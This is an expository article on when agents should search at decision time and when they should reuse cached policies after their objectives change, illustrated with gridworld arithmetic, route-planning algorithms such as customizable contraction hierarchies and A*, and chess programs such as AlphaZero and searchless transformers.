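# Runtime search and cached policies when an agent's objectives change

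## Planning, caching and the cost of a changed objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or, for some purposes, a rat in a maze. An agent can choose an action by predicting what each option would lead to and scoring the results. It can also reuse an answer stored from earlier computation, as a commuter does when taking the usual route without looking at a map. Reusing an answer takes little computation, but the answer was computed for a particular objective and may not suit a new one, such as reaching a different office after the commuter changes jobs.

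An *objective* is the standard used to score a decision. It can be a reward function, a goal state, a cost function or an instruction. Some agents, such as chess programs, always have the same objective, while others, such as route planners, may get a new one every few minutes with each customer. How often the objective changes plausibly affects which method an agent should use, and perhaps also which one it ends up with after training or evolution. Most of the vocabulary for this topic comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect numerical rewards.

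### One agent on a small grid

An agent on a five-by-five grid can step up, down, left or right. It has to reach a marked cell in the top right corner in as few steps as possible. The reward function for this objective gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives.

A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions. On the grid, it is an arrow in each of the 24 unmarked cells, and one good policy has "right" in the first four columns and "up" in the fifth. A *value function* is a stored estimate of how much future reward follows from a situation or an action. On the grid, it is a number in each cell, such as −1 next to the mark and −8 in the opposite corner. An agent that has these numbers and knows where each step leads doesn't need arrows, because it can always step to the neighbouring cell with the highest number.

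A *world model* predicts what follows from each action. The grid needs 100 predictions, one for each of four steps from each of 25 cells (a step into the wall leaves the agent where it was). None of them depends on where the mark is. Papers on reinforcement learning often include the reward function in the model, as *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) does. Keeping the two separate helps because a new objective replaces the reward function but doesn't change the predictions.

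*Runtime search* means generating options at the moment of decision, predicting their results with a world model and scoring them against the current objective. From the bottom left corner, the agent would look at its four possible steps, then at the steps available from each cell it could reach, and so on until it reached the target. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight steps, but a search that never expands the same cell twice needs at most 100 predictions.

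Reinforcement learning researchers mostly call runtime search decision-time planning. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the term usually means that the agent interacts with a world model to find out which actions would turn out well in its current state. In background planning, by contrast, the agent uses the model during training to improve a stored policy or value function. Alver and Precup point out that a decision-time planner usually discards its value estimates once it has picked an action, while a background planner keeps improving a cached estimate for many states well before it meets them. An agent with a world model therefore doesn't necessarily search at runtime, since it may use the model only to improve its cached policy or value function.

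If the mark moves to the bottom left corner, all 100 predictions still hold, and a search that receives the new mark finds a shortest route immediately. An agent that follows the cached policy gets further from the mark with every step, because every arrow points up or right. The value function ranks the cells in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The damage would be smaller if the mark moved down by only one cell, because the old arrows would still lead to it by a shortest route from 19 of the other 24 cells.

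### How long an objective must last

To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and amortized optimization spreads the cost of computing over many decisions. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the general problem as

$$y^{*}(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x)$$

where $x$ is the context, $y$ the answer and $f$ the score to minimise. For a robot, $x$ might hold the angles and velocities of its joints and $y$ the torques for its motors. An ordinary solver looks for a good $y$ each time a new $x$ comes up. An amortized method trains a model on many contexts until it can output an approximate solution directly from $x$. An *amortized policy* is a learned policy of this sort, and by Amos's account reinforcement learning handles control problems almost exclusively this way. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, draw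 the same line through the whole field: existing planning algorithms generally optimise afresh for each state, while methods that learn without a world model generally amortize.

What Amos calls a fully amortized model does not use the objective $f$ after training. This makes it fast, but also unable to respond to a new objective: if $f$ changes while the input $x$ stays the same, the model gives the same answer as before. In one of Amos's examples, a network that encodes images of handwritten digits solves a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the batch from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. If the network had taken an hour to train, it would have saved that much time after about 450 batches.

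The same sum works for any cache. Let $T$ be the cost of training for one objective, $c_s$ the cost of a searched decision and $c_p$ the cost of a cached one. Over $N$ decisions, search costs $N c_s$ and caching costs $T + N c_p$. Caching pays once the objective lasts longer than

$$N^{*} = \frac{T}{c_s - c_p}$$

decisions. On the grid, charge one unit for each prediction, each lookup of an arrow and each step of practice. A searched decision then costs up to 100 units and a cached one costs 1. Suppose the agent needs 10,000 steps of trial and error to learn its arrows. Then $N^{*}$ = 10,000/99, or about 101 decisions. For an objective that lasts 50 decisions, search costs 5,000 units and caching 10,050. For one that lasts 1,000 decisions, search costs 100,000 and caching 11,000.

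The figure of 101 is only a rough guide, because $N^{*}$ on the same grid can vary by a factor of about a hundred depending on how efficiently the agent caches and searches. An agent with a world model can learn its arrows without trial and error by sweeping over the cells in the background, setting each value to −1 plus the best value among the neighbours. Eight sweeps of about 100 predictions carry correct values to the far corner, which lowers $T$ to 800 and $N^{*}$ to about 8. A searching agent on a predictable grid can search once and walk the whole route instead of searching again at each step. On an eight-step trip, this reduces the computation per decision to 12.5 units and, with the original value of $T$, raises $N^{*}$ to about 870.

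The formula also leaves out deadlines. A robot that has to correct its balance within milliseconds can't wait for a slow search, however short-lived its objective. Amos cites this need for rapid execution as a reason the field relies so heavily on learned policies.

### The amortization gap and the stale cache

A cached answer is often somewhat worse than a searched one even when the objective has stayed the same. This shortfall is called the amortization gap, a term from variational inference, which is a statistical technique for models in which hidden variables $z$ give rise to an observation $x$. The statistician wants to know which values of $z$ are probable given $x$. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, so they choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and look for the member $q$ with the highest score $\mathcal{L}[q]$, which can never exceed $\log p(x)$, the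 log-probability of the observation under the model. They can run this optimization separately for every observation, or train an encoder network that outputs a $q$ for any observation in one pass.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided the total shortfall into two parts:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \big(\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^{*}]\big) + \big(\mathcal{L}[q^{*}] - \mathcal{L}[q]\big)$$

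Here $q^{*}$ is the best member of the family for that $x$. The difference between $\log p(x)$ and $\mathcal{L}[q^{*}]$ is the *approximation gap*, which exists because even the best bell curve may have the wrong shape. The difference between $\mathcal{L}[q^{*}]$ and $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is the *amortization gap*, which is the accuracy lost by using one network for all observations instead of optimizing separately for each.

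Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps by taking trained encoders and optimizing $q$ individually for samples of 100 to 1,000 training images. With bell curves for $q$ and handwritten digits as data, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap 1.34 (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). The amortization gap was larger than the approximation gap on pictures of clothing (4.22 versus 3.06) and on small photographs (37.47 versus 14.75). A bigger encoder reduced the amortization gap for clothing to 3.09. In a plot for a single image in *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018), the encoder gets reasonably close to the optimum in one pass, but gradient ascent, which raises the score in many small steps, ends up closer.

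For decisions, the amortization gap is how much worse the learned mapping's answer scores than the best answer for the same case, under the same objective. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, estimated this gap for policies that control simulated robots. They found that it was small relative to the total score and had a negligible effect on the finished policies' performance. It did matter during training, when poor estimates kept the agents from trying the most valuable actions.

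The grid can also show the gap when the mark is in the centre and the agent can store only five arrows, one per column. The outer columns can point inward without loss, but the middle column needs a single arrow, up or down, for all its cells. If that arrow is "up", an agent that starts anywhere in the top two rows ends up bumping against the top wall. A correct arrow exists for every cell, but the five-arrow table can't hold them all, so more memory closes the gap.

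More memory does nothing for a cache that has gone stale. Suppose the agent has a perfect policy $\pi_f$ for the old objective $f$, with no amortization gap at all, and then receives a new objective $g$ for which the best policy is $\pi_g$. If $J_g$ is the score under $g$, the agent loses

$$J_g(\pi_g) - J_g(\pi_f)$$

by carrying on as before. On the grid with the mark in the opposite corner, that loss is the difference between arriving in at most eight steps and never arriving. A bigger network or longer training on $f$ would only reproduce the old policy more faithfully. Marino and colleagues accordingly list the inability to take on new objectives as a separate drawback of ordinary policy networks. Such a network gets feedback from the objective during training, after it has produced an answer, and gets none while it is producing one.

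Their alternative stores skill at optimizing instead. The network receives the current estimate of the action and the gradient of the objective (the direction in which the score improves), and it revises the estimate over several rounds, five per decision in most of the experiments. Since the objective is supplied at runtime, it can in principle change at runtime. In a test on a simulated running robot, the experimenters replaced the value estimates used in training with estimates from a learned world model, and the optimizer immediately matched the performance of an agent trained with the new estimates. This was a fairly easy test, because both sets of estimates concerned the same reward. It does show that search and caching can be combined. Amos uses the term "semi-amortized" for this combination, in which a learned model still uses the objective.

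### What exactly has changed

People say that a task has changed when the goal moves, when a wall goes up across the grid, or when the agent starts from a different cell, but each change calls for a different fix. After the goal moves, the world model is still right but the cached policy is stale. After a wall goes up, the world model is also wrong, and a search that relies on it will plan routes through the wall until the agent corrects the model's predictions. A new starting cell makes neither the model nor the policy stale. A complete policy already has an action for every cell, and if a trained network fails from the new one, its training covered too few starting points.

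*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single "context" parameter to control the starting state, the way actions change the state and the reward, so changes to any of them can be studied in one framework. *Explore-Go* (2024) works in a similar framework and notes that in several environments from two popular benchmarks, Procgen and Minigrid, tasks differ only in where the agent starts. The shared framework is convenient for theory, but it also makes it easy to cite a result about one kind of change in support of a claim about another. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) separates "task generalisation" from "dynamics generalisation". In one dynamics test, Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values, then evaluated them at 1 and 2 times. Success on this test is evidence that an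 agent can cope with an unfamiliar body, but it is little evidence that the agent can switch goals.

Alver and Precup compared decision-time and background planning, and found that modern decision-time planners do as well as background planners or better, including when they transfer from one task to another. But in the transfer tests with these neural-network planners, the training and test tasks differed only in the agent's observations, so the objective stayed the same. In a simpler experiment, they changed the objective by moving the goal of a small gridworld after 25 episodes. The decision-time planner did better at first and then fell behind. It looked for only one step of improvement on a fixed base policy, whereas the background planner solved its whole learned model again each time. On this evidence, a shallow search can do worse than fully recomputing the cached policy, even when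 the objective changes.

It also matters whether anyone tells the agent about the change. A taxi passenger announces the new address, but in a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), the agent has to learn of the change from experience. In the version in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), an agent can finish at either of two end states, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. Then the reward of 4 drops to 1. This changes the best policy across the state space, since the agent should now head for the other end state. At first, though, the agent gets new experience only from the area around the devalued end state. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) counts a method as adaptive if it corrects its policy across the whole state space using only those local samples. Once the agent can gather samples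 from the full state space, most reinforcement learning algorithms adapt, with or without a world model. So search mainly helps an agent adapt faster after a reward change, and only if the agent has a correct, up-to-date estimate of the new reward.

### Three responses to a new objective

An agent whose objective changes can search. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims fast adaptation as the advantage of decision-time planning, provided the world model is accurate. The agent can instead retrain, spending $T$ again on a new cache, or it can cache for a whole family of objectives in advance. A *goal-conditioned policy* does the latter by taking both the objective and the situation as inputs. In Amos's notation, the designer moves the varying part of the objective from $f$ into $x$, where the network can respond to it. Successor features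 also cover a range of objectives, by letting one stored set of predictions serve many reward functions.

On the grid, a cache for the whole family is a set of 25 arrow tables, one for each place where the mark could be. At 10,000 units per table it costs 250,000 units to build. With the earlier prices for searched and cached decisions, the total costs are:

| Objectives and decisions | Search every time | Retrain for each objective | One cache for all 25 marks |
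|---|---|---|---|
| 1 objective, 1,000 decisions | 100,000 | 11,000 | 251,000 |
| 20 objectives, 50 decisions each | 100,000 | 201,000 | 251,000 |
| 200 objectives, 50 decisions each | 1,000,000 | 2,010,000 | 260,000 |

When all 1,000 decisions serve one objective, the ordinary cache needs by far the least computation. When they are split among 20 objectives, search needs the least. With 200 objectives, each just as short-lived, search needs almost four times as much computation as the large cache. The large cache's total falls below search's after about 2,525 decisions, however often the mark moves. The retraining column assumes that the agent overwrites its old table each time. If it kept the tables, it would gradually build the large cache anyway. The figure of 250,000 for the large cache is probably too high as well, since the best arrows are nearly the same for neighbouring marks and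 a network could exploit the overlap.

The large cache covers only 25 objectives. If somebody asks for a route that visits two marks in a given order, or one that avoids the middle column, none of the 25 tables is sure to contain it, but a search needs only a new way to score routes.

The hypothesis is that frequently changing objectives favour explicit search, which can accept a new objective at runtime, while fixed objectives favour heuristics, meaning stored rules or estimates that are useful for only one objective. The arithmetic of the grid supports the claim about fixed objectives fairly well. It supports the claim about changing objectives only if the changes are too varied, or the decisions too few, for a cache that takes the objective as an input to be worth building. Evidence on how often real systems meet this condition comes from route planners, game programs, animals, simulated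 robots and language models.

The answer matters for AI safety because people can more easily inspect and replace an objective when it is a separate input to the system than when training has spread it through thousands of heuristics. It also bears on a dispute among safety researchers over whether training can produce *internal search*, which is runtime search inside a network that nobody programmed to search.

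An agent that adapts quickly to a new objective may be searching at runtime, or it may be using a cached policy that already covers that objective. Two tests can help distinguish these cases. An experimenter can set an objective well outside the agent's training, where a cached policy should do badly but search with a sound world model should cope. The experimenter can also vary the time available for each decision, since search generally improves with more computation and a cache lookup doesn't.

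## Route planners when travel costs change

Road navigation is a convenient first case because researchers have measured the computing resources needed to search, to prepare a cache and to use it on the same map. A route planner represents the road network as a graph, in which vertices are intersections and edges are the stretches of road between them. Each edge has a weight, such as its travel time in minutes, and the planner looks for the path with the smallest total weight.

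The graph is the world model, and it changes only when somebody builds or removes a road. The objective consists of a destination, which changes with every query, and a set of weights. The weights change when one driver wants the fastest route and another the shortest, or when traffic builds up. Traffic can mean new travel times every few minutes, as Farhan and Koehler (2026) note in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*. A traffic jam is a fact about the world rather than a preference, but route planners handle both by changing the weights and leaving the graph alone. They can even treat a closed road this way, by giving its edge infinite weight.

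The standard test network for Western Europe has 18 million vertices and 42 million edges, counting each direction of travel separately (Dibbelt, Strasser and Wagner, 2015, *Fast Exact Shortest Path and Distance Queries on Road Networks*). A table of the distances between every pair of vertices, the counterpart of the grid's 25 arrow tables, would hold 3.2 × 10¹⁴ numbers and take up more than a petabyte. Many of those numbers would be wrong after the next traffic update.

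### Dijkstra's algorithm

The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, is pure runtime search. Take a network with three towns, A, B and C, and a service station S on the motorway from A to B. The weights in minutes, the same in both directions, are 2 for A–S, 2 for S–B, 3 for A–C and 4 for C–B. To find the fastest route from A to B, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give A a distance of 0 and every other place a distance of infinity.
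2. Pick the unfinished place with the smallest distance and mark it as finished. For each road leading out of it, add the road's weight to the place's distance, and record the sum at the other end if it improves on the number there.
3. Repeat step 2 until the destination is finished.

The algorithm starts from A and records 2 minutes for S and 3 for C. It finishes S next and records 4 for B. Then it finishes C. The route to B through C would take 7 minutes, so B stays at 4, and the algorithm finishes it last. A finished distance is final because any other route to that place would have to pass through an unfinished place that is already at least as far away, and with no negative weights, the rest of the route can't reduce the total.

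The algorithm uses the weights only in step 2, so new ones take effect immediately. But it is slow because it must process every place closer to the start than the destination is. On the European network, a query between random points takes 2.36 seconds on average (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025, in the survey *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies*).

Dijkstra's algorithm takes time $O(m + n \log n)$ on a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, and theorists have recently found faster algorithms. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025) gave the first algorithm to beat this bound on sparse directed graphs, and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) reduced the expected time to $O(m + n \log\log\log n)$ on undirected graphs. But both algorithms find the distance to every vertex, and even a linear-time algorithm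 for that problem has to read the whole map. To answer in milliseconds, a planner has to skip most of the map, which requires some results computed in advance and stored.

### Shortcuts tied to one set of weights

A *contraction hierarchy* stores this computation as extra edges. The program ranks the vertices from least to most important, with dead ends near the bottom and motorway bridges near the top, then removes ("contracts") them in that order. Before it removes a vertex, it checks whether the shortest path between any two of its remaining neighbours runs through that vertex. If so, it adds a *shortcut*, an edge between the two neighbours with the length of that path. The check is called a witness search because it looks for another path at least as short, which would make the shortcut unnecessary.

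A query then runs two searches, one forward from the start and one backward from the destination. Each follows only edges that lead to higher-ranked vertices, and the answer is the best route through a vertex that both searches reach. Few vertices can be reached this way, so both searches are short.

Suppose the nodes in the small network are ranked S, A, B, C, from lowest to highest. When the program contracts S, it compares the 4 minutes from A to B through S with the 7 minutes through C, and adds a shortcut A–B of weight 4. A query from A to B uses the shortcut and returns 4 minutes.

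Suppose instead that the program built the hierarchy during a jam that raised S–B to 8 minutes. The route through S took 10 minutes, so the witness search found the 7-minute route through C and the program added no shortcut. After the jam clears, a query still returns the 7-minute route because the hierarchy, like a stale cached policy, reflects the old costs. The search from A can't go through S, which ranks below A, and there is no shortcut to replace that route.

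A route planner can rebuild its precomputed data when travel costs change, but this takes too long if they change often. In the survey's comparison, a contraction hierarchy for Europe takes 109 seconds to build for travel times and 726 seconds for distances, even with parallel processing. Distances take longer because motorways are less clearly the best way to cover long stretches. If new traffic data came in every minute, the hierarchy would always be out of date.

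### Separating the map from the costs

*Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Dibbelt, Strasser and Wagner, 2015) presents a three-phase method that removes the dependence on weights by leaving out the witness search.

*Preprocessing* uses only the graph. The program looks for a small set of vertices whose removal would split the map into separate parts. Such sets are easy to find along rivers and mountain ranges, since few roads cross them. The program gives these vertices the highest ranks and repeats the procedure inside each part. Then it contracts the vertices in order from lowest rank to highest. Each time it contracts a vertex, it adds a shortcut between every two remaining neighbours that don't already share an edge, whether or not the shortcut is useful under any particular weights.

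*Customization* fills in one set of weights. Roads get their current costs and shortcuts start at infinity. The program then goes through all triangles of edges from the bottom up. If $v$ is the lowest-ranked corner and $u$ and $w$ are the other two, it sets

$$\ell(u,w) \leftarrow \min\{\ell(u,w),\ \ell(u,v) + \ell(v,w)\}$$

where $\ell$ is the weight of an edge. In a *query*, the program runs the same two upward searches as before, using these weights.

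In the small network, preprocessing adds the shortcut A–B whatever the traffic. Customization then gives it a weight from the triangle A–S–B:

| Objective | A–S | S–B | A–C | C–B | Shortcut A–B | Best route from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, clear roads | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | via S, 4 minutes |
| Minutes, jam after S | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 10 | via C, 7 minutes |
| Kilometres | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | via C, 4 km |
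| Minutes, avoiding the motorway | ∞ | ∞ | 3 | 4 | ∞ | via C, 7 minutes |

The rule above, called *basic* customization, is enough for correct answers. An optional *perfect* customization then goes through the triangles again from the top down and deletes edges that are useless under the current weights, such as the 10-minute shortcut during the jam.

If the travel cost of only one road changes, the program can update only the shortcuts that depend on it. Dibbelt and colleagues tested this by changing the cost of one random European road at a time, 10,000 times. With the better of their two rankings, an update took 0.045 milliseconds on average and 81 milliseconds at worst. The slow updates were for roads such as motorways, which are part of many shortest paths.

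Companies use both this method and a similar one, customizable route planning, according to Wagner's *Nearest-Neighbor Queries in Customizable Contraction Hierarchies and Applications* (2021).

### How many queries repay a customization

Bläsius and colleagues give these times for the European network with travel times as weights (they took the figures for ordinary contraction hierarchies from an earlier paper, whose authors used a slightly slower computer):

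| Method | Work per map | Work per set of weights | Average query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | none | none | 2,359 ms |
| Ordinary contraction hierarchy | none | 109 s | 0.11 ms |
| Customizable, basic only | 361 s | 0.58 s on 16 threads, 4.09 s on one | 0.30 ms |
| Customizable, basic and perfect | 361 s | 1.25 s on 16 threads, 10.76 s on one | 0.14 ms |

By the break-even formula, a full customization on one thread breaks even after 10.76/2.359 ≈ 4.6 queries, so in practice after five. On 16 threads, it takes 1.25 seconds, about half the time of a single Dijkstra query. This comparison slightly favors customization, because the 16 threads could have done 20 seconds of other work in that time, equivalent to about nine queries. The perfect customization alone adds 6.67 seconds on one thread and saves 0.16 milliseconds per query, so it needs about 41,000 queries to break even.

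A navigation service with millions of users gets far more than five queries between traffic updates, so plain search is a poor choice even though the weights change every few minutes. It is better to split the cache into a part that stays valid when the weights change and a part that the program can recompute in about a second. The customizable hierarchy, which isn't specialized to one set of weights, is only slightly slower than the ordinary one with travel times (0.14 milliseconds per query against 0.11) and is faster with distances (0.18 against 0.87).

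If every query comes with its own weights, for example because each driver trades time against fuel differently, each customization serves only one query. Farhan and Koehler point out that this typically takes more computation than a search without any index. The method in the other 2015 paper by Dibbelt and colleagues handles such queries by storing a list of costs with each shortcut instead of a single cost. The shortcut A–B would hold "4 minutes, 6 km", and the query would supply a weight for each. At 1 per minute and 0.5 per kilometre, the motorway costs 4 + 3 = 7 and the route through C costs 7 + 2 = 9. At 1 per minute and 2 per kilometre, the motorway costs 4 + 12 = 16 and the route through C costs 7 + 8 = 15.

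This stored computation takes the objective as an input. With eight kinds of cost per road, it reduced the average European query from 1,817 to 291 milliseconds, a speedup of about 6 times, compared with about 17,000 times for a full customization. The speedup is smaller partly because the program can't discard a route that some mix of costs might favour, so it has to keep parallel shortcuts between the same two vertices. It therefore contracts the graph only where this does little harm, removing dead ends, chains of vertices with two neighbours, and some vertices with three.

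### Guiding a new search with old distances

A planner can also cache distances for one set of weights and use them to guide a search under another. The usual method is A\* search, a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm. For each vertex $v$, it adds an estimate $\pi(v)$ of the remaining cost to the distance travelled so far, and it always continues from the vertex with the smallest sum. This estimate, called a heuristic, plays the same role as a value function, with costs in place of rewards. If $\pi$ never exceeds the true remaining cost, it is called *admissible*, and A\* is sure to find an optimal route.

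A simple admissible estimate is the straight-line distance divided by the top speed on the network. According to Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, this estimate is so loose that it speeds up searches on real road networks little or not at all. Strasser and Zeitz (2019), in *A Fast and Tight Heuristic for A\* in Road Networks*, got much better estimates from a contraction hierarchy built for travel times on empty roads (free-flow times). The hierarchy gives exact free-flow times to any destination, so this heuristic carries over between goals. Safety researchers dispute that A\* heuristics do so in general.

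In the small network, the free-flow times to B are 2 minutes from S and 4 from C. During the jam, A\* starts at A and computes 2 + 2 = 4 for S and 3 + 4 = 7 for C. The outdated estimate for S makes it take an unnecessary step, trying S first and finding a 10-minute route to B. Since C's sum is lower than 10, it tries C next and finds the fastest route, which takes 7 minutes.

An overestimate can be worse, because it can make A\* return a slower route. Suppose the cached times date from the jam, when B was 8 minutes from S, and the jam has now cleared. The estimated totals are 2 + 8 = 10 minutes through S and 3 + 4 = 7 through C. A\* reaches B through C after 7 minutes and stops without exploring the 4-minute route through S, because the estimate for S is higher. Not every overestimate leads to a wrong answer, but A\* is no longer guaranteed to find the fastest route.

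Strasser and Zeitz therefore require that no road cost less under the new weights than the free-flow distance between its two ends. Traffic, turn penalties and bans on motorways all satisfy this, because they only make travel more expensive. It follows that

$$\pi(u) \le w(u,v) + \pi(v)$$

for every road from $u$ to $v$ with new weight $w$, since driving to $v$ and continuing from there is one way of getting from $u$ to the destination. This condition, called feasibility, implies admissibility when the estimate at the destination is zero. It also keeps the search fast. With estimates that are admissible but not feasible, A\* may have to revisit vertices and can take exponential time in the worst case, as Werner and Zeitz (2022) explain in *Combining Predicted and Live Traffic with Time-Dependent A\* Potentials*.

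On a map of Germany with 16 million vertices, where Dijkstra's algorithm took about 1.9 seconds, Strasser and Zeitz measured the following averages:

| Objective | Extra length of the best route over free flow | Query time |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow travel time | 0% | 0.6 ms |
| Avoiding tunnels | 5% | 26 ms |
| Live traffic | 15% | 127 ms |
| Avoiding motorways | 42% | 343 ms |

The planner has to search more the further the new objective is from the cached one. But every answer in the table is optimal, and even the slowest case is about five times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. Unlike a stale policy, which gives worse answers, a stale heuristic only slows the search as long as it is still admissible.

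### Why roads are an easy case

Few other agents can expect results this good. A route planner's graph records exactly where each road leads, so prediction errors don't build up over a long route as they can with a learned world model. The leading methods are also provably exact, as Bast and colleagues stress, so they have no amortization gap. The planner returns the best route for the weights it receives, though that route can still turn out badly if the traffic data are wrong.

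Most important, the cost of a route is the sum of the weights of its edges. The best way from A to B is therefore the same whatever the driver does before A or after B, and one number is enough to describe a shortcut. A planner can also handle some restrictions that don't look like sums, such as height limits. For a truck 3 metres high, it can give every 2-metre tunnel an infinite weight.

Predictable rush hours are harder to handle, because the travel time on a road then depends on when the driver reaches it. Each shortcut needs a function that gives its travel time for any time of day. According to *Dynamic Time-Dependent Route Planning in Road Networks with User Preferences* (2015), these functions can become so complicated that customization may not be fast, even with few shortcuts. Werner and Zeitz estimate that one exact method of this kind could take hours to customize their networks.

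Their own solution relies more on search. It computes lower bounds from the predicted traffic and uses them to guide A\* through the live traffic, assuming that unexpected events only slow cars down. Queries take a few tens of milliseconds, and integrating new traffic data takes a fraction of a minute. The method also assumes that a driver who leaves later never arrives earlier. Without that assumption, finding the fastest route is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can find it efficiently on every network.

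## Chess and Hex programs with one fixed objective

A chess program's objective in every game is the same, to win or at least draw. Its world model is exact, because the rules determine which position follows from each move. If a lasting objective favours stored answers, chess programs should be able to do without most of their search. Some now play very well without search, but the strongest still search before every move.

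Researchers compare programs by Elo rating. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. The same program can get very different ratings against different opponents, so it is safest to compare ratings from a single tournament.

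### AlphaZero's search and training loop

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30⁶ = 729 million ways to play the next three moves on each side. A program has to choose which of these lines to examine. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero does this with the help of a neural network with two outputs. For a position $s$, the policy output gives each legal move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$. The value output estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

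AlphaZero's method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, gradually builds a tree of possible continuations. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small program of this type, in which one round of search, called a simulation, works as follows:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves that are already in the tree, always taking the one with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$.
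2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it and run the network on it. If the game has ended there, use the actual result instead.
3. Go back along the path and update each move's visit count $N(s,a)$ and average value $Q(s,a)$, reversing the sign at each step because the players have opposite interests.

The term $U$ is a bonus for moves that the policy considers likely but the search has rarely tried:

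$$U(s,a) = 1.5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.8 to capturing a pawn and 0.2 to a quiet retreat. After 16 simulations, the capture has 12 visits and an average value of 0.1, because the opponent has a strong reply. The retreat has 4 visits and an average value of 0.3. The capture scores 0.1 + 0.37 = 0.47 and the retreat scores 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54, so the next simulation tries the retreat. After 800 simulations, the retreat might have 600 visits, and the program would then play it because it chooses the most visited move.

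For training, the program plays against itself and searches at every move. It records each move's share of the visits, $\pi(a)$, and the result of the game. It then adjusts the network's value output to predict the results, and its policy output to match the visit shares by minimising

$$-\sum_a \pi(a) \log P(s,a)$$

In the example, training raises the retreat's probability from 0.2 towards 0.75, so the next search starts with a better guess and can improve on it again. The network becomes both an amortized policy for the program's search and the heuristic that guides it.

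This makes the search less flexible than Dijkstra's algorithm. The search uses the objective directly only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. Everywhere else, it relies on a network trained for one objective.

### Copying Stockfish into a single network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network could replace search entirely. They took 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on one machine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To choose a move,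 the network scores every legal move and plays the best.

The student can't have just memorised the answers, because almost every new game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, though only 1.3% of the test puzzles started from a training position.

Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same method, in their tournament. Each played once with 400 simulations per move and once with the value network alone, which scored the position after each legal move. The table gives ratings, with average time per move in brackets:

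| Program | Without tree search | With tree search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's student and Stockfish | 2299 (57 ms) | 2711 (1,525 ms) | 412 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 (127 ms) | 2470 (293 ms) | 478 |
| Leela | 2418 (117 ms) | 2858 (116 ms) | 440 |

These differences roughly measure the amortization gap. By the Elo formula, each program without search would score only 6% to 9% against its searching counterpart. The differences probably understate the full gap, because 400 simulations or 50 milliseconds per move don't find the best possible answer. When Stockfish could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves instead of spending equal time on each, its rating rose to 2935.

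Some of the student's shortfall has other causes. Its input didn't include earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position. It also tended to stop making progress in winning positions where it scored many moves about equally. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%, so the student got some help from search.

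The student reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that when it lost to other programs, it was usually because of one tactical blunder in the game. A program that searches is likely to find the refutation, which human opponents may miss.

The stored skill also depended on familiar positions. A smaller student with 9 million parameters fell from a rating of 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps the same objective. Its training data had covered too few positions of this kind.

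### Searchless play in 2025 and 2026

Better network designs have since closed part of the gap. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the 270-million-parameter student with 30 times less computation per move, mainly by giving the network a better representation of how squares relate to each other. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used a 191-million-parameter network trained on games that Leela had played against itself with search. They fixed the old student's rating at 2299 for comparison. The new network rated 2374 when it played the policy's top move, a gain of 75 points with 56 times less computation. It rated 2466 when it scored the position after every legal move, a gain of 167 points with about a third of the computation. Much of the 412-point gap therefore came from the student's design and training rather than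 from a limit on what a single network can store.

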